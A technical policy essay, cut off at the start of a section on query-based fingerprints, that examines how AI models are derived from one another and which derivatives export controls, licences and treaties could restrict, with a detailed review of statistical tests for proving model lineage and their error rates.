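# Which derivatives of a controlled AI model should an agreement restrict?

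## How one AI model is made from another

A derivative of an AI model is a later model made from an earlier one or with its help. Governments and companies restrict particular models, but a restriction that covered only the original would achieve little, because whoever holds a model can alter it for a small fraction of what it cost to build, and the altered version is, strictly speaking, a different model. The United States created an export control on the most advanced AI models in January 2025 and withdrew it in November 2026. Companies attach conditions to the models they publish or sell access to, and some researchers have drafted treaties. Whoever writes such a restriction has to specify which later models it covers besides the original, which is called the controlled model, or parent.

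Drafters can classify a later model as a derivative if it reuses the parent's weights, was trained on the parent's outputs, has the same architecture, has the same training data, or is as capable as the parent. Understanding which models these criteria cover requires knowing roughly how developers build a model.

### What a model is made of

An AI model of the kind at issue is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the US export rule just mentioned, describes how developers make one. They first write code for the architecture, which is the design of the mathematical operations and their arrangement. At this point the program produces nothing meaningful. The developers then feed it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates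 its outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of billions of weights.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the file containing a leading model's weights at several terabytes, which makes stealing it awkward but possible. A thief who succeeds has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. By contrast, Toner pointed out, secrets about design and training often come down to a few sentences, which researchers carry in their heads from one employer to the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security put its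 control on the weights, noting that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train.

The training data for a leading model includes text collections of several trillion words, examples that people wrote by hand, rankings of competing answers, and text that other AI models generated. One model's outputs can therefore become another's training data. Most people encounter a model only through its outputs. A developer can keep the weights private and still sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. The customer never holds the model, and the developer can monitor what customers do and cut them off.

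### The routes from one model to another

The simplest way to make one model from another is to copy the file. The copy has the same weights and architecture, and it behaves the same way. It doesn't include the training data, but its weights still reflect the effects of training on that data. Copying is also hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall weights published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gave the example of Mistral AI, a French developer that released its Mixtral 8x7b model this way.

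Quantising means storing each weight at lower precision, such as rounding 0.4837 to 0.5. An eight-bit version of a sixteen-bit model is half the size, and according to *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) the loss of accuracy is minimal. Quantising needs no new data. It changes nearly every number in the file, so a rule that protected only the exact file would miss the quantised copy. The larger pattern in the weights survives, however. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), researchers quantised a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series to eight bits and then to four. A broad measure of how closely two sets of weights are related stayed between 0.999 and 1.000, while a finer measure was 0.947 at eight bits and 0.357 at four. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, also reduces the computing resources needed to run a model.

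Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. A developer might fine-tune a general model on medical text, or on a language that the original handled badly. Others use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and NTIA observed that they can then distribute the result freely. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, and it usually takes far less computing than training the original model did. Developers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Fine-tuning can become the building of a new model simply by running for longer, and nothing in the procedure marks the point at which this happens.

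Merging combines the weights of several models into one set. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) notes that the ingredients are typically fine-tunes of the same base model. In the simplest case each merged weight is an average:

θ_merge = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two ingredients and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the mix. A merged model therefore has two parents or more. There are stranger variants. In a method named Param Δ, developers subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to a newer base model. What comes out contains the old fine-tuning without the old base, and a drafter who writes "reuses the weights" has to decide whether a borrowed difference counts.

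Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In white-box distillation the developer has the teacher's weights, so the student can also learn from the teacher's internal signals, while in black-box distillation the developer has only the teacher's answers. Today the word often means prompting one model for text and training another on that text. The student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights, and the two may have quite different architectures. Toner described the technique as ordinary. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil from commercial models in their research. Toner also warned against overrating distillation, saying that it speeds up or replaces certain phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model.

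Distillation and fine-tuning often occur together, so a model can descend from one model through its weights and from another through the outputs it was trained on. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models and trained them on outputs from its own model R1. Other groups then built twelve further models on those two. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measured how far each model's responses had moved towards R1's, relative to the Qwen starting point, and the result was positive for all fourteen models on both probes. That is good evidence that a teacher's influence can outlast a further round of training, though testing known descendants cannot show how often the measure would flag an unrelated model. The weights still show descent from Qwen. *Who Built This Model?* compares the larger of the two distilled models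 with its Qwen base, and the broad kinship score was again at least 0.999.

The last method is fresh training, in which a developer sets the weights to random values and trains from there. The developer may reuse a known architecture, a known dataset, or both, but does not need the earlier model's weights or outputs. The cost is close to the full price of training.

### What an export control, a licence and a treaty need

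An export control binds whoever sends a controlled thing abroad or passes it on once it is there. The 2025 US rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any end user in any destination. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulatory text in the policy database AGORA, places the duties on exporters, reexporters and transferors, and a note extends coverage to foreign-produced weights modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The exporter has to classify the model before shipping it, so it must be able to apply the definition from its own files. US export law also depends heavily on what the exporter knew. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the chip rule that rescinded the 2025 rule, an exporter who wants to show that it lacked "knowledge" of a forbidden use needs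 records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, and has to treat missing information as a warning to resolve before going ahead. Shipping a covered model without government permission is an offence.

That permission is also called a licence, but a licence that restricts derivatives usually means a contract setting the terms on which a developer lets others use its model. A contract binds only those who agree to it. Somebody who downloads a fine-tuned version from a third party may never have agreed to anything, which is why some developers require everyone who redistributes the model to accept limits on redistribution too. NTIA considered such terms hard to enforce. The developer has to find the breach, sue, and persuade a court that the defendant's model came from its own. If it wins, it gets a remedy against that defendant, but other copies are unaffected.

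A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superhuman AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, outlined an international body that would monitor development and enforce bans on large training runs, and acknowledged that verifying compliance is difficult. A cap on the scale of training does not by itself settle the status of derivatives, because quantising a model involves no training. If a treaty is to cover derivatives, inspectors from rival states must be able to apply its definition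 to the same evidence and reach the same answer, because a finding that one model descends from another may amount to accusing a government of breaking the treaty.

Anyone who has to prove that one model was made from another starts with poor records. *modelDNA* (2026) reports 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and cites a study in which more than 60 per cent of the models there had no documented parentage. Documentation can also mislead. Reflection-70B was released in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

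### Rules about models and rules about conduct

An agreement can restrict models or conduct. A model rule covers a model because of what it is or where it came from, no matter who holds it now. A conduct rule forbids people from doing something, such as copying weights out of a building or collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. Terms of service are conduct rules, and the leading US developers cited theirs when they accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. Toner classified the breach as contractual. The dispute had reached the Senate by April 2026.

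The 2025 US export rule had both kinds of provision, one covering models and the other covering what operators do. The note on fine-tuned and quantised weights covered models. The bureau's guidelines for approved data centre operators covered conduct, and allowed an operator to fine-tune a controlled model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. Staying within that limit did not release the resulting model from control. The guidelines also left operators free to offer API access to models.

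Conduct rules and model rules have different effects when a model changes hands. Suppose a developer breaks its contract by training a model on outputs it was not allowed to use, then publishes the model. A conduct rule applies only to the developer. Under a model rule, every hospital and university that downloads the model in good faith is holding a restricted item. Account records and emails can show what a person did, but enforcing a model rule requires evidence about the model or a credible history of it.

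### An example family

A hypothetical parent model, P, and eight other hypothetical models make the choices easier to compare. P took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its developer keeps the weights private, sells access through an API, and forbids customers from training other models on P's outputs. An agreement now restricts P.

| Model | How its developer made it | What it takes from P |
|---|---|---|
| A | Quantised P | Weights, at lower precision, and architecture |
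| B | Fine-tuned P with 2% more compute (2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Weights as a starting point, and architecture |
| C | Trained P further with 50% more compute (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Weights as a starting point, and architecture |
| D | Trained a model of a different architecture on P's outputs, against P's terms of service | Outputs |
| E | Trained a model on D's outputs | Nothing directly; P's influence arrives through D |
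| F | Trained from scratch on P's architecture | Architecture |
| G | Trained from scratch on P's data | Training data |
| H | Built independently; scores the same as P | Nothing |

A, B and C also inherit the effects of P's training data through the weights. Their developers must have obtained P's weights, either with permission or by theft. The developers of D and E never had P's weights, and E's developer may never have heard of P. Only H has a fixed ability score. F could be far weaker than P if its developer had little computing power, and D could be strong or weak depending on what else went into its training.

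*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived if somebody made it by processing a base model after release, for example by further training or quantising, and as unrelated if its developer trained it independently from scratch. By this definition, A, B and C are derived, while F, G and H are unrelated, although F has P's design and G has P's data. D fits neither category well, because its developer started from new weights but depended on P throughout, and E is even further removed from P. The definition suits the paper's purpose of helping a model owner tell whether a suspect model is a reworked copy of its own. Someone worried about what a model can do would start with H, which shares only its score with P.

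The developers of these eight models know how they made them, or at least know the part they did themselves, but a regulator or court usually does not, and may have only a file of weights or an API that returns answers. Which of A to H should an agreement restrict, and which could anyone identify?

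## What a test of descent can prove

A regulator without records of how a model was made can still use a lineage test, a statistical test of whether a suspect model descends from a named parent. Some lineage tests compare the models' weights and others compare their answers, but the reasoning is the same. The tester starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, then scores their similarity and compares that score with the scores of pairs known to be unrelated. The p-value is the probability that unrelated models would score at least as high as the suspect pair. If it falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

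Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test that needs only black-box access, meaning that the tester can query the suspect but does not have its weights. (A tester with white-box access has the weights.) The tester draws up to 3,000 short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it the same way. Each prompt goes to the candidate parent f and the suspect g, and the tester records the first token, a word or piece of a word, that each returns. Their similarity is the share of the T prompts on which the tokens match:

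μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts x for which f(x) = g(x))

The tester then measures the suspect's similarity μᵢ to each of several control models, which cannot be its ancestors. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that μ is no greater than μᵢ. The tester declares descent only if the suspect is significantly more similar to the candidate parent than to every control. Because making many comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, the thresholds are stricter than 0.05 for all but the largest p-value. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on. On two collections totalling over 600 public models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs that the test flagged were real parent and child, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real pairs.

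### Why the unrelated models decide the result

A rejection in this test means that the suspect agrees with the candidate parent more often than with any control. Descent would explain that, but so would a poor set of controls. Suppose the candidate parent and the suspect both write computer code and the controls are general chatbots. Two coding models with no common ancestry will agree with each other more than either agrees with a chatbot, and the tester will wrongly infer descent. The test can also miss a real child if one of the controls is itself a derivative of the parent, because the child may agree with that control as often as with the parent.

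Nikolić and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the test with only four randomly chosen controls. The share of correct flags fell to 55 per cent on the collection of ten general-purpose base models and below 10 per cent on the other collection, whose 57 base models included medical and coding specialists.

Testing with more prompts finds more related models, but it can also make each flag less reliable. On the more varied collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real pairs found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent. The extra prompts made the test sensitive to fainter resemblances, some of which were between models with no common ancestry. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for badly chosen controls or for independent models that behave alike. Nikolić and colleagues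 accept that only experiments can measure those other errors.

*modelDNA* recounts a public dispute in July 2025 that raised the same issue. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their weights. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before somebody compared it with the range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. That range makes the number far more informative, but the comparison is fair only if the unrelated pairs are as alike in size, design and training data as the disputed pair.

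A test of descent must also compare models under matching conditions. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied a related problem, whether an API is serving the model it claims to serve. Probes calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged honest models in long conversations, in the worst case every time. Drawing the reference answers from the claimed model on the same conversation history reduced the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, to 5.6 per cent.

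In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) reran the test by Nikolić and colleagues and found that its accuracy depended on the prompt format. They measured the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The test scored 0.461 when they gave base models plain text but queried many suspect models in a chat format, and 0.988 when both got plain text. A regulator therefore can't assume that a test will be as accurate in its own case as it was in a published paper.

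### Similarity, dependence, direction and the exact parent

"Derived from P" is a much stronger claim than "similar to P", and a drafter who treats a test result as proof of derivation needs to know which claim the test supports.

Similarity is the easiest to establish, but it can mislead about descent. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared the words each model ranked most likely to come next, as read near its final layer. The average overlap was 0.48 between models trained on identical data with no shared weights, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their documented bases, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. The two higher figures each come from only three pairs, and correcting for shared vocabulary narrows them to 0.35 and 0.33. Even so, G, which has P's data but none of its weights, could look as close to P as B does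 on this measure.

Dependence is a narrower claim, that two models share a random starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for it using the weights of both models. The order of the units in a neural network layer has no meaning. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and ordinary training treats the units alike, so shuffling P's units produces copies that were just as likely to arise as P itself. The tester compares P and each copy with the suspect model. If the suspect is independent, P should be no closer to it than the copies are. If the suspect started from P's weights, its units are still in P's order, so P is closer to it than the copies are.

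With 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.01, but a quicker version of the calculation produced values around 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest the computer's number format could represent. Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 dependent ones. It also did not flag two models trained on the same data from different random starts.

These p-values are exact if P's training met the test's conditions. The test assumes nothing about the suspect model, so the developer of a controlled model could vouch for the assumptions without trusting the suspect model's developer. But the null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights, so Zhu and colleagues count a student distilled from a teacher's outputs as independent of the teacher. By this test, A, B and C depend on P, while D, E, F, G and H do not.

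Dependence is symmetric, so if B depends on P, then P depends on B. B and C also depend on each other, although neither came from the other. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that compares two models against an uncorrelated baseline and, if it rejects the null hypothesis, deems one to be derived from the other. That conclusion needs evidence from outside the test. Zhu and colleagues showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, but concluding that Miqu was derived from Llama requires knowing which came first. Dated training records can show this. Sometimes the model files can also establish direction. A can't be the source of P, for example, because rounding discards digits that P still has. *modelDNA* also cites methods that rebuild directed family trees from distances between weights, though handling undocumented merges and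 distillation remains an open problem.

The last claim is that the parent is P and not P's sibling. This matters when an agreement restricts one model but not a close relative. Wu and colleagues took five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into published base models, and ranked 33 candidates by similarity to each. The documented base always ranked in the top two, but first only once. For two of the five, a chat version of the same base ranked first. Some candidate always ranks first, even when the parent is not on the list. When the researchers removed the true base, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases.

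Better-looking results often come from easier tests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tracing all 76 derivative models in its test to the right source, but the choice was among six families of models, so a correct match doesn't show which model in the family was the parent. Given access to weights, *modelDNA* picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models. It declares a tie when two candidates from the same family have probabilities within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

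With white-box access, a tester can prove that two models are not independent and can often narrow down the parent, but may still need dates or records to show which model came from the other. With black-box access, a tester can observe only that the models' answers agree, and has to rule out common data, distillation and common purpose by other means. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same provenance group, so a positive result from their black-box test would also not distinguish a parent from a sibling.

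### How often a flag is right

Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 models, of which 50 are true derivatives of P. The test finds 95 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. On average it flags 47.5 of the 50 derivatives and 99.5 of the other 9,950 models, so only about a third of the flagged models are derivatives. This happens even though the test is working as specified, because unrelated models far outnumber derivatives.

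| False positive rate | Derivatives flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 47.5 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 47.5 | 1 | 98% |

A real test with comparable numbers, by Zhang and colleagues, found 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, on a benchmark of 770 pairs of which 98 were related. About 93 per cent of its flags on that benchmark would be right. In the scan of 10,000 models, about 31 per cent would be right, because derivatives make up 0.5 per cent of the models scanned, while related pairs made up nearly 13 per cent of the benchmark.

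A regulator would therefore want a false positive rate near 0.01 per cent, which is hard to demonstrate by experiment. The benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so a single mistake would give a rate of 0.15 per cent. *modelDNA* reports no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8 per cent. Showing a rate below 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error. Those pairs would also have to be independent, which they aren't when the same few models recur in many of them. The exact p-values of Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem, because a threshold of 0.0001 gives a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent by construction, if the assumptions about P's training hold and the tester has the suspect's weights.

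How strongly a flag supports a claim of descent also depends on the evidence that preceded it. A developer suing over a licence has usually picked out one defendant for a reason, such as a former customer whose new model gives oddly familiar answers. Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the earlier evidence put the chance of descent at 10 per cent, a positive result from the 95 per cent and 1 per cent test raises it to 91 per cent. If the chance was only 0.5 per cent, as in the blind scan, the same result raises it to 32 per cent, which is too low for the claim to succeed.

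An agency that compiles a list of restricted models is doing something much closer to the blind scan, especially if it finds candidates by sweeping a public repository. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it would wrongly list about 100 models, harming everyone who had downloaded one. The agency could treat a flag as grounds for demanding training records, or run another test before listing a model. Another test helps only to the extent that its errors have different causes. If shared training data caused the first false positive, another comparison of answers may well produce the same error.

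Even the bottom row of the table is troubling for an accusation under a treaty, because a government could act on the one wrong flag. The accusing state would also have to show which model descended from which, and that the parent was P itself, since using a permitted sibling of P would not be a breach. The accused state would want to run the test itself. In the Pangu dispute, the analysis disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party was able to rerun it. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement. When a result is positive, *modelDNA* describes the weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from X", which is a fair description of what a test can contribute to any of these proceedings.

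### Testing many candidate parents at once

All this assumes that the tester has a single parent in mind. With 50 candidates and a 1 per cent chance of error on each, the chance of at least one false match is about 40 per cent if the errors are independent. Picking only the best match would also miss some of a merged model's parents. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, designed a procedure that considers all the candidates together and returns a set of models, which may be empty. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

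1. The tester sends the same prompts, 100,000 by default, to the suspect and to every candidate. For each prompt and candidate the tester records a distance from the suspect's answer. In the simplest version the distance is 0 if the next tokens match and 1 if they don't. Another version compares the meanings of the answers.
2. For each candidate i, the tester computes how far its average distance lies below or above the average for the whole pool, and divides by a measure of the variation across prompts. The result, tᵢ, is strongly negative for a candidate that is unusually close to the suspect. The lowest value in the pool is the test statistic.
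3. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. To see what the lowest value would look like in that case, the tester shuffles the distances among the candidates, prompt by prompt, and recalculates, 1,000 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a value at least as low as the real one.
4. If the p-value is at or below the chosen level α, say 0.05, the tester moves the closest candidate out of the pool and into the provenance set, then repeats the test on those that remain.
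5. When the p-value rises above α, no remaining candidate stands out, and the tester stops.

The unrelated models in the shrinking pool serve as the background, so nobody has to pick separate controls, but the choice of models for the pool matters as much as the choice of controls would have.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability that the set contains every true parent is at least 1 − α, usually 95 per cent. This guarantee does not limit how many models in the set are not parents, so a set containing every candidate would satisfy it. They also prove that if every true parent is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by some fixed margin, the probability that the procedure recovers exactly the true parents approaches 1.

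Lowering the significance level α makes the test more likely to miss a parent, because the tester stops sooner. A significance level normally limits false alarms, which here means adding a candidate when none stands out. In the experiments, coverage improved as α rose when a true ancestor was in the pool. A regulator who lowered α from 0.05 to 0.01, expecting 99 per cent coverage, would therefore make omissions more likely.

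The larger difficulty is the proof's definition of a true parent. The paper first defines one as a model from which somebody made the suspect by lighter customisation, such as fine-tuning or quantising. The proof instead counts as true parents the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, and these may not be the models it came from. Qiu and colleagues found that similarity declines with each generation, so a grandparent is not among the closest models, although their experiments count it as a true ancestor. Every pool has a closest member, so the proof's definition finds a parent even in a pool that contains none. And if B was made from P, and the pool contains both P and its quantised copy A, the definition will probably count A as a parent of B too, because A behaves almost exactly like P.

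The reported results are still good. The researchers assembled 455 public models with up to three generations of descent, and built test pools from true ancestors and randomly chosen unrelated models. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96 per cent of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. On a smaller collection that Nikolić and colleagues had checked partly by hand, the better version of the procedure identified the right parents, or correctly returned nothing, more than 97 per cent of the time. But random unrelated models are the easy case. When the suspect had one ancestor or none in the pool, performance declined as the pool grew, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to models from the parent's family appearing among the candidates.

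They also propose using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score" that an accused developer could cite in its defence. The score averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it contained one or two. That separation is useful, but a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85 per cent probability of innocence, and a high p-value can also come from too few prompts or from a pool that omits the real parent. If the p-values behaved as the proof describes, those for innocent models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. An average above 0.85 suggests that the test is more lenient than its stated level, at least on randomly assembled pools.

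The benchmark's parentage labels come from what developers declared on Hugging Face, in a field that *modelDNA* describes as optional and unverified. The benchmark also leaves out models with more than 3 billion weights. A model like P would be far larger, and its most likely false matches would be a few rival models trained on much the same public text.

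## Counting any model that reuses the weights

The simplest definition of a derivative is a model whose training started from the controlled model's weights. This covers what governments worry about most, which is someone obtaining the weights and modifying them. Read literally, it misses A and any merge of two fine-tuned copies of P, because neither quantising nor merging involves training. Defining a derivative as a model whose weights were computed from the controlled model's weights would include both. It might also include D, because D's developer computed its weights from P's answers, which come from P's weights.

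A version that keeps A and leaves out D would count a model as a derivative if its developer produced its weights by altering, combining or further training the controlled weights, in whole or in part, or the weights of another derivative. D falls outside because its developer began with random weights. A student that learned from P's internal signals also falls outside, even though its developer must have had P's file. The definition needs "in part" because developers sometimes reuse only some of a model's layers, and it has to mention other derivatives because someone who fine-tunes B never touches P's own file. A model made with the Param Δ method would also count, since the method combines numbers from the old model with numbers from a new one.

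### How the US framework worded it

The Bureau of Industry and Security used a criterion of this kind in its 2025 rule, which added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled goods. The entry covered the weights of advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the amount used to train P. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, a comparison that belongs with the criterion of equal capability.

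The worldwide licence requirement had exceptions. A developer could send weights without a licence to a company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if the company stored them in a facility that met the bureau's security conditions. The facility could not be in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

The bureau exempted all open-weight models, in line with its general practice. An exemption like this also needs to address derivatives. Suppose B's developer had permission to hold P, fine-tuned it to make B, and posted B's weights on a public site. An exemption that depends only on publication would release B from the control, although P's developer never released P. A drafter could avoid this by exempting an open-weight derivative only if the parent's developer had published the parent.

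The rule also covered models made outside the United States, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology. In AGORA's copy of the text, weights made abroad came under US law, whatever their destination, if they met the 4E091 description and came from a "plant" (here, a data centre) containing advanced chips that were themselves under US control.

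The note on fine-tuned and quantised weights was part of this provision and covered any foreign-produced item "further trained or modified via post-training techniques". The note matters for B because B's developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold, and could otherwise have argued that its own training fell far short. Even without the note, the rule covered F, G and H, whatever their ancestry, if their developers trained them with enough computing and kept the weights private.

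The wording still had two problems. First, the note did not specify what the item must be further trained *from*. An American lawyer would infer that it means 4E091 weights, but treaty inspectors from rival states might disagree. Second, the note sat inside a provision about chips. If a company abroad quantised P on an ordinary computer, a literal reader could conclude that the resulting copy, A, did not come from a covered plant. The government would probably answer that A is still P, an American item wherever it goes, but then the note adds little for quantised copies of American models. A rule about descent works better if it doesn't also depend on the machine used.

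The bureau also warned cloud companies that if they rented out computing to train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the listed places, they should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. A company that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

The framework is not in force. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The later chip rule that National Law Review described completed the withdrawal, and AGORA lists the framework as defunct. Drafters can still use its definition of a derivative as a non-binding precedent.

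### How a licence words it

Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License (2024), which governs a family of open-weight models, covers the "Llama Materials", including the trained weights, and any "derivative works" of them. The licence does not define "derivative works", a term from copyright law. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, so a court might have to decide how the term applies to them. Anyone who distributes the materials or a derivative work must include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". A developer who uses Llama to create or improve another model and distributes that model must also begin its name with "Llama".

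The naming duty also applies to a developer who used only Llama's outputs. If P's developer had published P under these terms, D would have to carry P's name, though the US note would not have covered D. The wider wording is easier to accept in a licence because the duties are light. Having to rename a model is a much smaller burden than having to ask a government before sending it abroad.

### Comparing the weights directly

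A tester who has both files can run the independence test by Zhu and colleagues, which checks whether the suspect's units are still in P's order. The quick version works on one layer at a time. The tester measures how similar each unit in P is to each unit in the suspect, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Each unit pairs with the one in the same position if the suspect started from P, while the pairing is random if the two models are independent. The tester then calculates a p-value directly from how close the pairing is to the original order, without making thousands of shuffled copies.

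The experiment covered 12 fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine models that other developers had trained independently with the same architecture. One of the fine-tunes, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2, and the test still detected its connection to Llama 2.

The exact p-values require both models to have the same architecture. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues built a version that compares activations, the signals units produce when both models process the same input. The tester matches up the units of the two models and then measures how alike the matched units are. The output behaved like a p-value on 141 independent pairs, spreading about evenly between 0 and 1, though it is not a true p-value. On dependent pairs it was close to zero, even where the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

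This version can also find partial reuse. Meta made two smaller models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B, by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model each of their layers came from. So if an agreement covers models that reuse the weights "in whole or in part", a tester can check for partial reuse, at least when the weights are available.

### Reading the parent's training order

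A palimpsest is a parchment that somebody has scraped and written on again, with traces of the old writing still showing. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found something similar in language models. Each passage of training data leaves a trace, and later passages partly overwrite it, so a finished model gives slightly higher probability to text from late in its training. Fine-tuned versions inherit this pattern. The test looks for it as follows:

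1. P's developer draws a random sample of passages from P's training data, with a record of when each one came up in training.
2. The tester finds the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage, and divides it by the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated to P. This corrects for the fact that some passages are simply easier to predict.
3. The tester calculates the rank correlation between these corrected probabilities and the training order.
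4. The tester converts the correlation into a p-value.

In symbols, the statistic is

φ = ρ(log[μ_S(xᵢ) / μ₀(xᵢ)], tᵢ)

where μ_S and μ₀ are the probabilities from the suspect and the reference model, xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its place in the training order, and ρ is the rank correlation. If P's developer shuffled the data at random, as developers usually do, an unrelated model can match the order only by luck. The p-value is therefore exact, whatever the data contained.

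That last property makes the test valuable. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found independent models that behaved more alike than a parent and its derivative, because the independent models had been trained on similar data. Testing for training order avoids this problem. When they tested a model whose developers had used nearly the same data in a different order, the correlation was close to zero. The test would therefore not identify G as a derivative of P, even though G has all of P's data.

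The researchers ran the test on over 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, leaving them much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked on models trained much further. The p-value was still below 10⁻¹⁰ after another 544 billion tokens and below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion.

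These results took a lot of querying because the correlations are typically only between 0.001 and 0.1. The ordinary fine-tunes needed 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, while the model with 2.3 trillion tokens of extra training needed 256 million. The method ideally uses the suspect's probabilities, but it also gave low p-values when the suspect returned only its next word.

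The larger obstacle is that somebody must have the parent's training order. P's developer has it, or could have kept it, but may not want to show P's training data to a court or a foreign inspector. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. An agreement could also require developers of controlled models to keep a sealed record of the order, which would cost very little compared with training the model.

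This test does not match a rule about weights. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of P's training run, and D is not independent of it, because D's developer trained it on text that P generated. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether a student trained from new weights would inherit a detectable trace, and I suspect any trace would be faint.

A positive result would therefore be strong evidence of some dependence on P, but a regulator would need the weights to be sure that the dependence came from reuse.

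The same idea can work on text alone, without access to the suspect model. In one version, the developer repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under the reshuffled ones. On very small models this took as few as 320 tokens, but it stopped working once somebody fine-tuned the parent on 1 per cent as many documents as were in its original training data. That is too fragile for a rule meant to cover B, which had 2 per cent more compute.

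### Fingerprints read through queries

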